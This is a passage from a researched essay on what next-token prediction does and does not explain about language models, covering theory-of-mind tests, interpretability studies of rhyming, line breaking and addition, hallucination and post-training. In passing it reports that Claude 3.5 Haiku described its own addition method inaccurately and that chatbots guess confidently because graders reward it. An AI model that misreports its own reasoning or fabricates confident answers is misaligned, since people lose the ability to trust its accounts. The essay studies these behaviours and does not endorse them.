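A head that carries Noor's belief might handle beliefs specifically, or it might handle anything that can go out of date. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, compared false beliefs with two other cases. In one, someone photographs a scene that then changes, and the question is what the photograph shows. In the other, a Python program copies a list and then changes the original. The copy keeps the old values, but a second name for the same list would give the new ones.

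The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model. For each of its 1,920 attention heads, they recorded the head's output on one prompt, inserted it into a matching prompt and measured how much the answer changed. This identified two largely separate groups of heads. Heads around layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief still matched the world. Heads in later layers retrieved the answer, attending to the old location or the new one depending on that signal.

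The first group served the same function in all three tasks. Across all heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for Python and 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The researchers also steered 22 of these heads along directions calculated from each task. On belief stories, the direction from photographs moved the model's scores towards the other answer by 23.2 points, the direction from beliefs by 20.9, and the direction from Python by 15.6. When the researchers shuffled the directions among the heads, the effect stayed within 1 point. Transfer was weaker on Python, where the directions from the other tasks had less than 40% of the effect of Python's own direction.

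This is hard to explain by style and topic, since a Python program and a story about a hairdresser share almost no wording. It also counts against the idea that the model has machinery only for minds. The human brain appears more specialized for minds, since a region near where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responds more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has computations specific to beliefs. Their evidence suggests that the model represents that Noor's information is out of date and uses this to predict what she will say. This is "representing a belief" in a weak sense, but not a general understanding of what beliefs are.

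### Small changes that defeat the models

A model that tracks what characters know should still answer correctly when a change to the story changes what they know. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early dispute over whether language models can do this. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had an assistant write forty new false-belief tasks, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, then altered tasks of this kind, including one in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person believed it held chocolate.

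Later models do better on most changes of this kind, though not all. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all post-trained to reason at length before answering. The models were nearly perfect on standard false-belief stories. On 14 new questions based on Ullman's changes, Claude got full marks on ten with its reasoning switched on. With it switched off, Claude's total score was equivalent to full marks on seven. De Haan and colleagues think this suggests that such training makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new ability.

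Almost every model failed the other four questions. Two involved transparent containers, and GPT-5 got half marks on these while the other models got none. All the models failed the remaining two, in which an object lay on top of something instead of inside it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and while Adu is away, Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, the flower is in plain view. In its reasoning, Claude classified this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

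Claude seems to have recognized a familiar plot and applied its usual ending. de Haan and colleagues offer another explanation, that the questions require picturing the scene. As Millière and Buckner point out, a model can fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. The expected answer is also debatable, because a person might well glance first at the spot where they left the flower. Four questions are too few to decide between these explanations.

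Larger tests show a similar bias in some models. On one set of reworded stories, o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, correctly answered every question about false beliefs but only 36% of those about true beliefs. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, with 38.5% correct on false beliefs and 80.5% on true ones. Sahin and colleagues cite a study in which researchers searched for especially difficult combinations of people leaving, talking and moving things. GPT-4o scored 9% on these and Llama-3.1-70B scored zero. Sahin and colleagues add that adults sometimes fail altered versions too, so it is unclear how much this fragility distinguishes models from people.

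*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give someone else a false belief, rather than just report what someone believes. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, people about 55% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 34%. A fixed answer such as "the old location" would be little use in this task. But these models are post-trained, so their success is weaker evidence of what they learned from next-token prediction.

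### Representing a belief and holding it

To answer questions about David and the wine correctly, a model has to represent both that the wine is in the fridge and that David thinks it is in the garage. If it adopted David's belief, it would no longer represent where the wine is. Representing a belief is therefore different from sharing it, and a model can predict conspiracy theorists well without accepting their theories.

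It can be unclear whether a model has a view of its own. Andreas says that the network trained on the encyclopedia was plainly not an agent as a whole, since one article might contradict the next. Andreas also describes a test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that uses questions people online usually get wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories about other subjects. The prompt seems to have changed whose answers the model was predicting.

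Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested when it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a model. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease and whether to order a test. They estimated a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. The estimated belief could change as a model reasoned, so it may belong to one conversation rather than to the network in general. This finding concerns how the model itself answers and acts, so it is separate from the ones about David and Noor.

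None of these experiments tests for experience, and Zhu and colleagues warn against taking theirs as evidence of consciousness. An internal state that represents "this character is in pain" helps a network predict that the character will ask for a doctor, whether or not the network feels anything.

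## How models compute a token: planning, counting, arithmetic and word statistics

A network can contain a state that tracks a board or a character's belief and still make most of its predictions from word statistics. To find out what it does on a particular task, researchers trace the steps from the text to the next token and then interfere with them. They have done this for rhyming, ending a line of text and adding two numbers. In the first two tasks, the network computes things many tokens before it needs them, even though it was trained to predict only the next one.

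### How later tokens shape earlier computation

In "The keys to the cabinet", the word after "keys" is "to". It would be about as likely after "key", so recording that the noun is plural does little to help predict it. The plural becomes useful only several words later, when the verb arrives. Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can lead a network to compute such a feature at "keys":

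- The error on the very next token, "to", changes what the network computes at "keys". They call this direct learning.
- The error on a later token, such as "are", runs back through attention and changes the computation at "keys". This is pre-caching.
- The network uses the same weights at every position. In "The keys are", the plural helps immediately, and the weights that improve there also operate in the cabinet sentence. This is circuit sharing.

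To separate these influences, the researchers calculate the gradient twice, the second time blocking any signal through the chosen position and layer. The difference between the two results is the part that flowed through that point, either from the next token's error (direct) or from later errors (pre-cached). The gradient that remains with the block in place is the shared part. The three parts add up exactly to the whole gradient.

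The researchers then train a network, fit a probe for a feature, and retrain the network from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they measure how far each part of the update moves the probe's reading towards its final value. They add up these movements to get each part's contribution to the feature.

The researchers first checked their reasoning on an artificial task. Each sequence begins with ten random tokens and continues with ten tokens drawn from those that most often followed the token A in the first half. Recording that the previous token was A does not help a network predict the next token in the random half, but it is necessary for predicting the second half. When they stopped errors on later tokens from changing the computation at earlier positions, the networks could not learn the task at all.

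The same method helps explain why networks trained on Othello represent the board unevenly. Rofin and colleagues called a disc useful if changing its owner would change the set of legal next moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of training contributed to representing useful discs and other discs, in arbitrary units.

| Part of the training signal | Useful discs | Other discs |
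|---|---|---|
| Error on the next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Errors on later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Weights shared between positions | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The error on the next move did not detectably contribute to representing discs that don't affect that move. The other two parts did, so the network still learned to represent those discs, but less reliably. This fits the earlier finding that such networks often recover just enough of the board to work out the legal moves. The figures come from a single training run and cover only the 16 central squares.

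Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on simple children's stories. Blocking the signal from later tokens raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Probes could identify parts of speech about equally well whether or not the signal was blocked, so the networks could learn simple grammar without it, but they lost something else that the stories require.

It is often possible to predict a token several places ahead from a network's current activity, but this is weak evidence that the network plans ahead. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, the features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to this look-ahead than features that mainly affected the prediction of the next token. The researchers infer that look-ahead arises largely because the same information helps to predict several neighbouring tokens. Better evidence of planning would be that changing the activity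 for a future word also changes the words leading up to it.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's feedforward layers using 30 million "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognizable concept. The researchers traced which features promoted which others on a given prompt to form a hypothesis about the mechanism, then tested it by changing those features in the original model.

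They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The tracing suggested four steps:

1. At "it", features for the sound of the line's ending become active.
2. At the line break, these activate features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit".
3. As the model produces the second line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable.
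4. Just before the last word, they promote "rabbit" itself.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added one for "green", one position at a time. This intervention affected the last word only when they made it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" alone changed the middle of the line to suit "habit", so the feature influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

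Researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. One poem opens with moonlight that "casts its gentle light". Adding the "green" feature changed the next line from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

The 70% is how often the model wrote towards a word that the researchers had inserted. It doesn't measure how often the model plans a word without that intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned a word, or their tools may have lacked a feature for it.

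Pretraining can reward this kind of planning even though the network doesn't write any text at that stage. Poets often choose a rhyme before they finish the line, so a good guess at the last word also helps the network predict the words before it. Training can then use the errors on all of those words to adjust the computation at the line break. But Haiku had also been through post-training, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the mechanism came from next-token prediction.

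Planning also seems less common, or shorter in range, than the rabbit couplet might suggest. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler tests on many models. Steering their internal activity could change a rhyme or the answer to a question, and the circuits resembled those in Haiku. Under the stricter standard in *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, a model plans only if one internal representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was coming. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

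### Counting characters to end a line

Court rulings, old emails and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line ends, a network needs the number of characters already on it, the maximum number that fit, and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, since it is only a sequence of tokens.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles this. In their main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit and the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were changed to 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

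The researchers traced the computation through these steps:

1. In the first two layers, several attention heads jointly estimate the number of characters since the last line break. They roughly multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens.
2. At each line break, the network records the length of the line that has just ended.
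3. Other heads compare the current count with that length. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line, so together they estimate how many characters remain.
4. Near the end of the network, features combine this estimate with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long, they raise the probability of a line break.

The network represents each count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 counts would be either very spread out or too close together to tell apart. The curve also makes the comparison in step 3 possible. Attention heads rotate one curve so that each character count lines up with a slightly greater line width, which makes the match strongest just before the line is full. The small network in the modular addition experiment used circles in a related way.

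When the researchers removed the part of the activity that carries the character count, the prediction loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, and this alone changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers make it fail. Some of the counting heads attend to "@@", which programmers' tools use in lists of code changes, where the count may need to start from that marker. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum passage without changing the line's length drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. A line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79, remained the most likely next token after most of the 180 two-character insertions the researchers tried. Most of the few insertions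 that seriously disrupted the prediction were also related to code.

A table of recent words could not predict line breaks well, because the same words need a break at one line width and not at another. Models can learn to do this without post-training. Gurnee and colleagues cite a study that found line breaking among the 400 most prominent skills of the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters and was trained only on next-token prediction.

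The mechanism is approximate, however. Probes for the character count were typically off by about five characters. The researchers also drew a flat boundary through the averages of the two quantities in step 4 and tested how well it separates real positions. Given one position where the line should break and one where it should not, the boundary ranks them correctly 91% of the time. For every word too long to fit on the line, an ideal predictor would transfer the word's probability to the line break, but Haiku doesn't appear to do so.

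Other models do not always count this way. Bassi and Tomar, in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models on four tasks, including indentation and the depth of nested brackets. They found the curves where a network could work out the quantity from nearby tokens. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* adds that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

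### Adding numbers with partial rules

Addition has an exact method that works for numbers of any length, so it is a good test of whether a language model learns a general procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four pretrained models that had no extra training on arithmetic. They focused on Llama3-8B, a Meta model that represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

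For a problem such as "226 − 68 =", the researchers replaced the activity of one part of the network at a time with that part's activity on a different problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feedforward layers in the second half of the network raise the score of the answer. They then replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activity. On a scale from 0 (every part averaged) to 1 (the intact network), the circuit scored 0.96. They used only problems that the model solved, so this figure measures how much of a correct calculation the circuit accounts for, not how good the model is at arithmetic.

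About 200 neurons in each of these later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep the score high. Most of them respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. No single neuron needs to identify the answer. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns, and it is the correct answer to 226 − 68.

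Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns of this kind. A match required only that the inputs that activated a neuron overlap with the pattern by more than 0.6. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized table. About half a million additions of whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000, so 3,200 neurons could not store them all at one addition per neuron.

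In the modular addition experiment, a trigonometric method replaced memorized answers during training. Nikankin and colleagues found no such replacement in the model they studied. The partial rules accounted for most of its arithmetic from early in training and gradually developed into their final form.

Lindsey and colleagues later found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had learned to produce that explanation from text in which people explain addition, separately from learning to add.

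The feature for the memorized sum of 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature also helps to predict finishing times in a table of astronomical observations, and a list of phrases containing "6 + 9" would not help with either task.

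Gurnee and colleagues cite studies in which language models arrange numbers along a helix, which allows addition by rotation. The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 repeats its response every ten numbers, just as a point moving along a helix returns to the same side on each turn.

These mechanisms are not shallow statistics as defined, because they contain states that represent properties of the numbers and the result. But a collection of partial rules may fail on numbers that too few of its rules cover, whereas the schoolbook method of carrying digits works for numbers of any length.

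### Word statistics and stored text

Some mechanisms inside language models are much closer to a table of word sequences. Nikankin and colleagues build on a 2021 study that treated feedforward neurons as a kind of memory. It found that particular neurons became active for particular n-grams or topics, and that their output raised the scores of tokens that could plausibly come next. This is close to what an n-gram model does, although the network stores the associations in its weights. Together with the bigram circuits that form early in training, these neurons are direct evidence that language models use word statistics.

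A neuron can also start by detecting a surface pattern and later respond to text that lacks it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy". It later responded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which means the same thing but does not contain "iy".

Measuring how much of a model's behaviour such associations explain is harder. One way is to count how often an n-gram rule and a network pick the same most likely token, but a high figure can mislead, as the two-writer example shows. After many answers, a predictor that tracks the writer always favours that writer's usual word. A bigram model favours whichever word came last, which is the usual word 90% of the time. The two therefore agree in 90% of cases, although only one tracks the writer. Their losses differ more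 clearly, at 0.47 bits for the predictor that tracks the writer and 0.68 for the bigram model. Agreement on the top word ignores the rest of the distribution and how the network computed it.

Verbatim memorization is stronger evidence about mechanism. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that models can memorize fragments of their training text word for word. A model is very unlikely to reproduce a long, distinctive passage by chance. The small model described earlier had a loss of 4.3 bits per token on ordinary web text, and at that loss a typical 50-token passage has a probability of less than one in 10^64. A model that reproduces such a passage exactly must have stored it, at least in some compressed form.

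The training objective encourages memorization. If a licence or a famous speech appears thousands of times in the training text, storing it removes nearly all the loss on each copy. Some text, such as a telephone number, may follow no rule that the model could learn instead. But extracting a passage from a model does not show what share of its ordinary output is copied, which depends on how often people give it the beginning of something it has stored.

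A single mechanism can also combine memorizing and generalizing. Haiku adds 36 and 59 using a memorized fact about single digits, as a person would, but it can use that fact in sums and citations it has never seen.

### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz argue that we should ask which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than whether language models as a class rely on shallow statistics or on something deeper. A single model contains mechanisms at several levels, from stored passages and n-gram detectors to general circuits, and the simpler ones remain alongside the more sophisticated ones.

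They distinguish three levels at which a model might be said to understand something. At the first, the model has a feature that connects different descriptions of the same thing. Anthropic found a feature in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers raised this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. At the second level, the model connects such features into facts and tracks changes. At the third, it learns a principle that unifies many facts, as the modular addition network did.

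Calling these levels "understanding" assumes that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Critics who think understanding requires a body or an intention to communicate would reject the label, but they could still accept that mechanisms of different kinds coexist.

A single answer can involve more than one mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". One path went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", so the intermediate step mattered. They also found a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so the answer came partly from two-step reasoning and partly from a learned association.

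This makes it risky to generalize from correct answers. If a model has a direct association for Dallas but must combine two facts for an obscure town, its success with Dallas is weak evidence that it will get the town right. Beckmann and Queloz say that this mixture of mechanisms significantly affects how far people can trust models' answers.

### How complete these explanations are

The rhyme, line-break and addition mechanisms are among the clearest researchers have found, so they are not a random sample of what models do. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their readable network imitates the original imperfectly, and it takes the original's attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. In one of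 their examples, an important step changed the attention patterns, so the method could not detect it.

Researchers can also easily look for the wrong thing. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with probes alone and made little progress, because they were testing for quantities that Haiku did not represent separately. They found the right quantities only after examining features that a program had extracted without being told what to look for. They still do not know how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the line width.

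Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. The change is partly due to concern that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more important to inspect their internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

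Cammarata thinks the outlook for reverse-engineering may be far better than researchers had believed. In a preliminary study of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting their positive and negative activity separately, and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new estimate depends on what counts as one function and how much weak activity is included. Labeling each neuron also doesn't explain how thousands of them jointly produce an answer, which took the most work to establish even for adding two numbers.

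## What the objective still predicts, and what later training changes

Tracing a mechanism takes a lot of work, even for adding two numbers, so it would help to learn something about a model from its training. The objective doesn't determine the mechanism, but the deflationary case is right that it is evidence about the model. Researchers have used it to predict some failures correctly.

### Likely answers are easier

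McCoy, Yao and colleagues, in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), suggest studying a language model as a biologist studies an animal, by asking what problem it developed to solve. For a language model, that problem is predicting internet text. They therefore expected models to do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks with only one right answer.

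Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how likely the output is as text. In rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, "bjy" can only stand for "owl", so a perfect decoder gives every other word a first factor of zero. An imperfect decoder might give "owl" a first factor only 20 times that of "own". If "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" after "Are they now building a bridge of their", the product of the two factors favors "own" by 50 to 1.

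GPT-4 made this mistake with this sentence. The researchers had taken a set of ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with an unlikely one, and then enciphered the sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more likely sentence more often than the correct one.

The main study tested five models on 11 tasks. For tasks with whole sentences, the likely answers came from a news site. To make unlikely ones, the researchers replaced some words, then shuffled all but the first and last, which gave answers such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They also compared common tasks with equally simple rare ones. The table gives results for GPT-4, including some from a longer 2023 version of the paper, *Embers of Autoregression*.

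| Task | What varied | Common or likely case | Rare or unlikely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap "a", "an" and "the" with the word before | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of words, or the second letters | The task | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | The task | 80% | 32% |

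GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the web, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. By comparison, people mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% on sorting numbers in one order and 80% in the other.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general decoding procedure, which would work equally well for every shift and every sentence. They don't fit a table of word sequences either, since a table could not decode a new sentence. GPT-4 seems to have learned an unreliable decoding method and filled the gaps with likely text. When it could barely decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

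McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. They expect any system that models the distribution of text to do better when the correct answer is likely text, and any system that learns statistically to do better on common tasks. The results are therefore evidence about learning from text in general more than about predicting the *next* token.

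### The same tests on a reasoning model

Unlike the models in that study, OpenAI's o1 learned during training to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on an early version. Its accuracy on rot-13 was much higher, but it still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, a gap no smaller than GPT-4's.

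The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, perhaps because both were easy for o1. When the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It scored 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters.

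These figures describe models from 2023 and 2024. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on a related task, counting letters. They gave the right count 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% with a lot of it. Two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The test did not compare likely and unlikely answers, so we can't tell from it whether that effect has faded. But it does show that letter counting, a well-known weakness of language models, is not a permanent consequence of how they are trained.

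### A shortcut that hides the problem

Critics of next-token prediction often point out that errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error at each token, about 87% of 200-token answers would contain a mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that this is a problem with generating text, which a program that checks the answer and backtracks might solve. They are more concerned that training could fail to produce an accurate predictor.

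They designed a simple path-finding task to test this. Several separate paths lead away from a starting point. The network receives a shuffled list of links, the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them. Suppose the links are 7→31, 12→40, 3→56, 12→7, 31→88 and 40→3, the start is 12 and the goal is 56. The answer is 12, 40, 3, 56. Working backwards is easy because only one link leads to 56 and only one leads to 3. But the network has to write 40 before 3 and 56, so it must look ahead.

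During training, the network predicts each number from the correct numbers before it. To predict 3, it only has to find the link that starts at 40, and the same shortcut works for every later number. Once the network has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing more from those numbers about reaching the goal. Only the first choice requires planning, and the network must trace every link back to get it right. Tracing some of the links doesn't improve the prediction, so the gradient provides little guidance.

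The researchers trained networks on up to 200,000 examples until the networks answered all of them correctly. On new maps of the same shape, the networks did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When the researchers started a network down a random path, it almost always followed that path to the end, even if the path did not lead to the goal.

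Transformers and Mamba, a recurrent design, both failed, so the failure doesn't come from the architecture. Both kinds of network learned the task easily when they had to write the path backwards. In another version, the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with uninformative tokens, so the networks had to predict the whole path from the map. This worked on some of the easier maps, but on most maps the networks could not learn even the training examples.

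A network that planned would have a lower prediction loss than one that took the shortcut, since guessing the first step among five paths adds 2.3 bits. But training on correct prefixes provides no gradual route to planning, much as it provides no gradual route to inverting a hash function. The need for a gradual route may also explain why models can still learn to plan rhymes. Choosing a rhyme early helps a model predict several of the words leading up to it, whereas planning on these maps helps it predict only one token.

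Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same thing happens with stories, where an author has to work out the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. They also cite theoretical work showing that networks can learn otherwise intractable problems if the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer.

### Why models invent birthdays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model will produce some false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. One of its examples is birthdays. If a model has learned nothing about when a certain person was born, the best it can do is give each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 8.5 bits. Any date it then writes has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong.

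Saying "I don't know" would avoid the error, but biographies rarely contain those words after "was born on". If a model gave them half of its probability, its loss would rise by one bit every time a date followed. The model spreads its probability over the whole year, so it isn't confident in any date, but once a program has picked one, the sentence reads exactly like a true one.

To make the argument general, the researchers compare writing true statements with recognizing them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and a statement counts as accepted if the model gives it more than a certain probability. For a model whose probabilities match the training text reasonably well, they prove that

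share of false statements written ≳ 2 × share of statements misjudged

When facts follow no pattern, a model can only guess which statements about them are true, so it misjudges about half of those statements, and nearly everything it writes about such facts is false. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how often this happens. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

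According to Kalai and colleagues, these errors come from fitting the distribution of language, so a system that fit it without predicting one word at a time would make them too. The errors are avoidable, though. A program could answer only what it can find in a list or work out with a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict text poorly.

Post-training could teach a model to admit uncertainty, but developers mostly judge models by tests that discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model that is 30% sure of an answer would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by abstaining. If the test deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would lose six points on average, and answering would raise the model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure. So next-token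 prediction explains why a base model writes falsehoods, but chatbots keep guessing confidently largely because of how people grade them.

### Objective, data or architecture?

People often attribute every failure of a language model to next-token prediction, but these failures have different sources.

| Failure | Main source |
|---|---|
| The answer drifts towards likelier text | Fitting the distribution of text, together with an imperfect grasp of the task |
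| Rare tasks go worse than common ones | The data, which contain few examples of them |
| The network can't choose the first step of a path | Training on correct prefixes |
| The model invents a birthday | Fitting the distribution of text, together with data that seldom state the fact |
| The model repeats a popular myth | The data, which contain the myth |
| A trigram model writes "She was completely out of his mind" | The architecture, which can't use the word "she" |

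The last example is adapted from Kalai and colleagues, who prove that a trigram model must choose the wrong pronoun at least half the time if "he" and "she" are equally common.

Letter counting is harder to classify. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words for McCoy and colleagues, so it had the information about their letters even though it reads tokens instead of letters. The success of reasoning models suggests that counting errors came from lacking a sequence of steps for using that information, rather than from the format of the input.

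### Training on ratings and checked answers

Premise 1, that developers trained the model only to predict the next token, is false of chatbots, including the ones that struggled with ciphers. Post-training often begins with examples of good responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens at this stage, but from different text. The objective changes when developers train the model with human ratings or checked answers.

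To train a language model with human ratings, developers ask people to compare responses and say which they prefer. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. They then adjust the language model so that it more often produces responses the reward model scores highly.

When answers can be checked automatically, a program can replace the reward model. It gives a response a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Training then raises the average reward. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this method as the dominant way to post-train reasoning models, especially for mathematics and code.

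In one common method, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and training compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If correct solutions earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions, which score 0.75 above the average, and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, which score 0.25 below it. If all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

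These objectives no longer reward the model for matching what people write. A correct solution that nobody would have written gets the same reward as one from a textbook. The model still outputs a probability for every possible token, but this is no longer simply an estimate of how often that token would come next in human text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the base version of GPT-4 gave accurate probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Options it rated at 80%, for instance, were right about 80% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities were less accurate.

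### Does later training change what the model is?

Training a chatbot to answer questions makes answering questions one of its functions, by the argument that Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate with Play-Doh and WD-40. A chatbot that gives a plausible but false birthday is therefore failing at that function, even though it may be predicting text well. The philosophers add that people who think of models as mere token predictors will find it hard to see how the models could be dangerous, or how anyone could blame the models for biased answers.

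The journalist Kelsey Piper makes a related argument in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument. Piper asked the base model GPT-2 who was president in 1880. GPT-2 continued the question as if it were part of a history book and invented a detail about a president who resigned "under fire". When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that text too instead of following the instruction. Chatbots follow such instructions and can write deliberately unlikely sentences on request. Piper concludes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see in AI comes from the work developers do after building the predictor.

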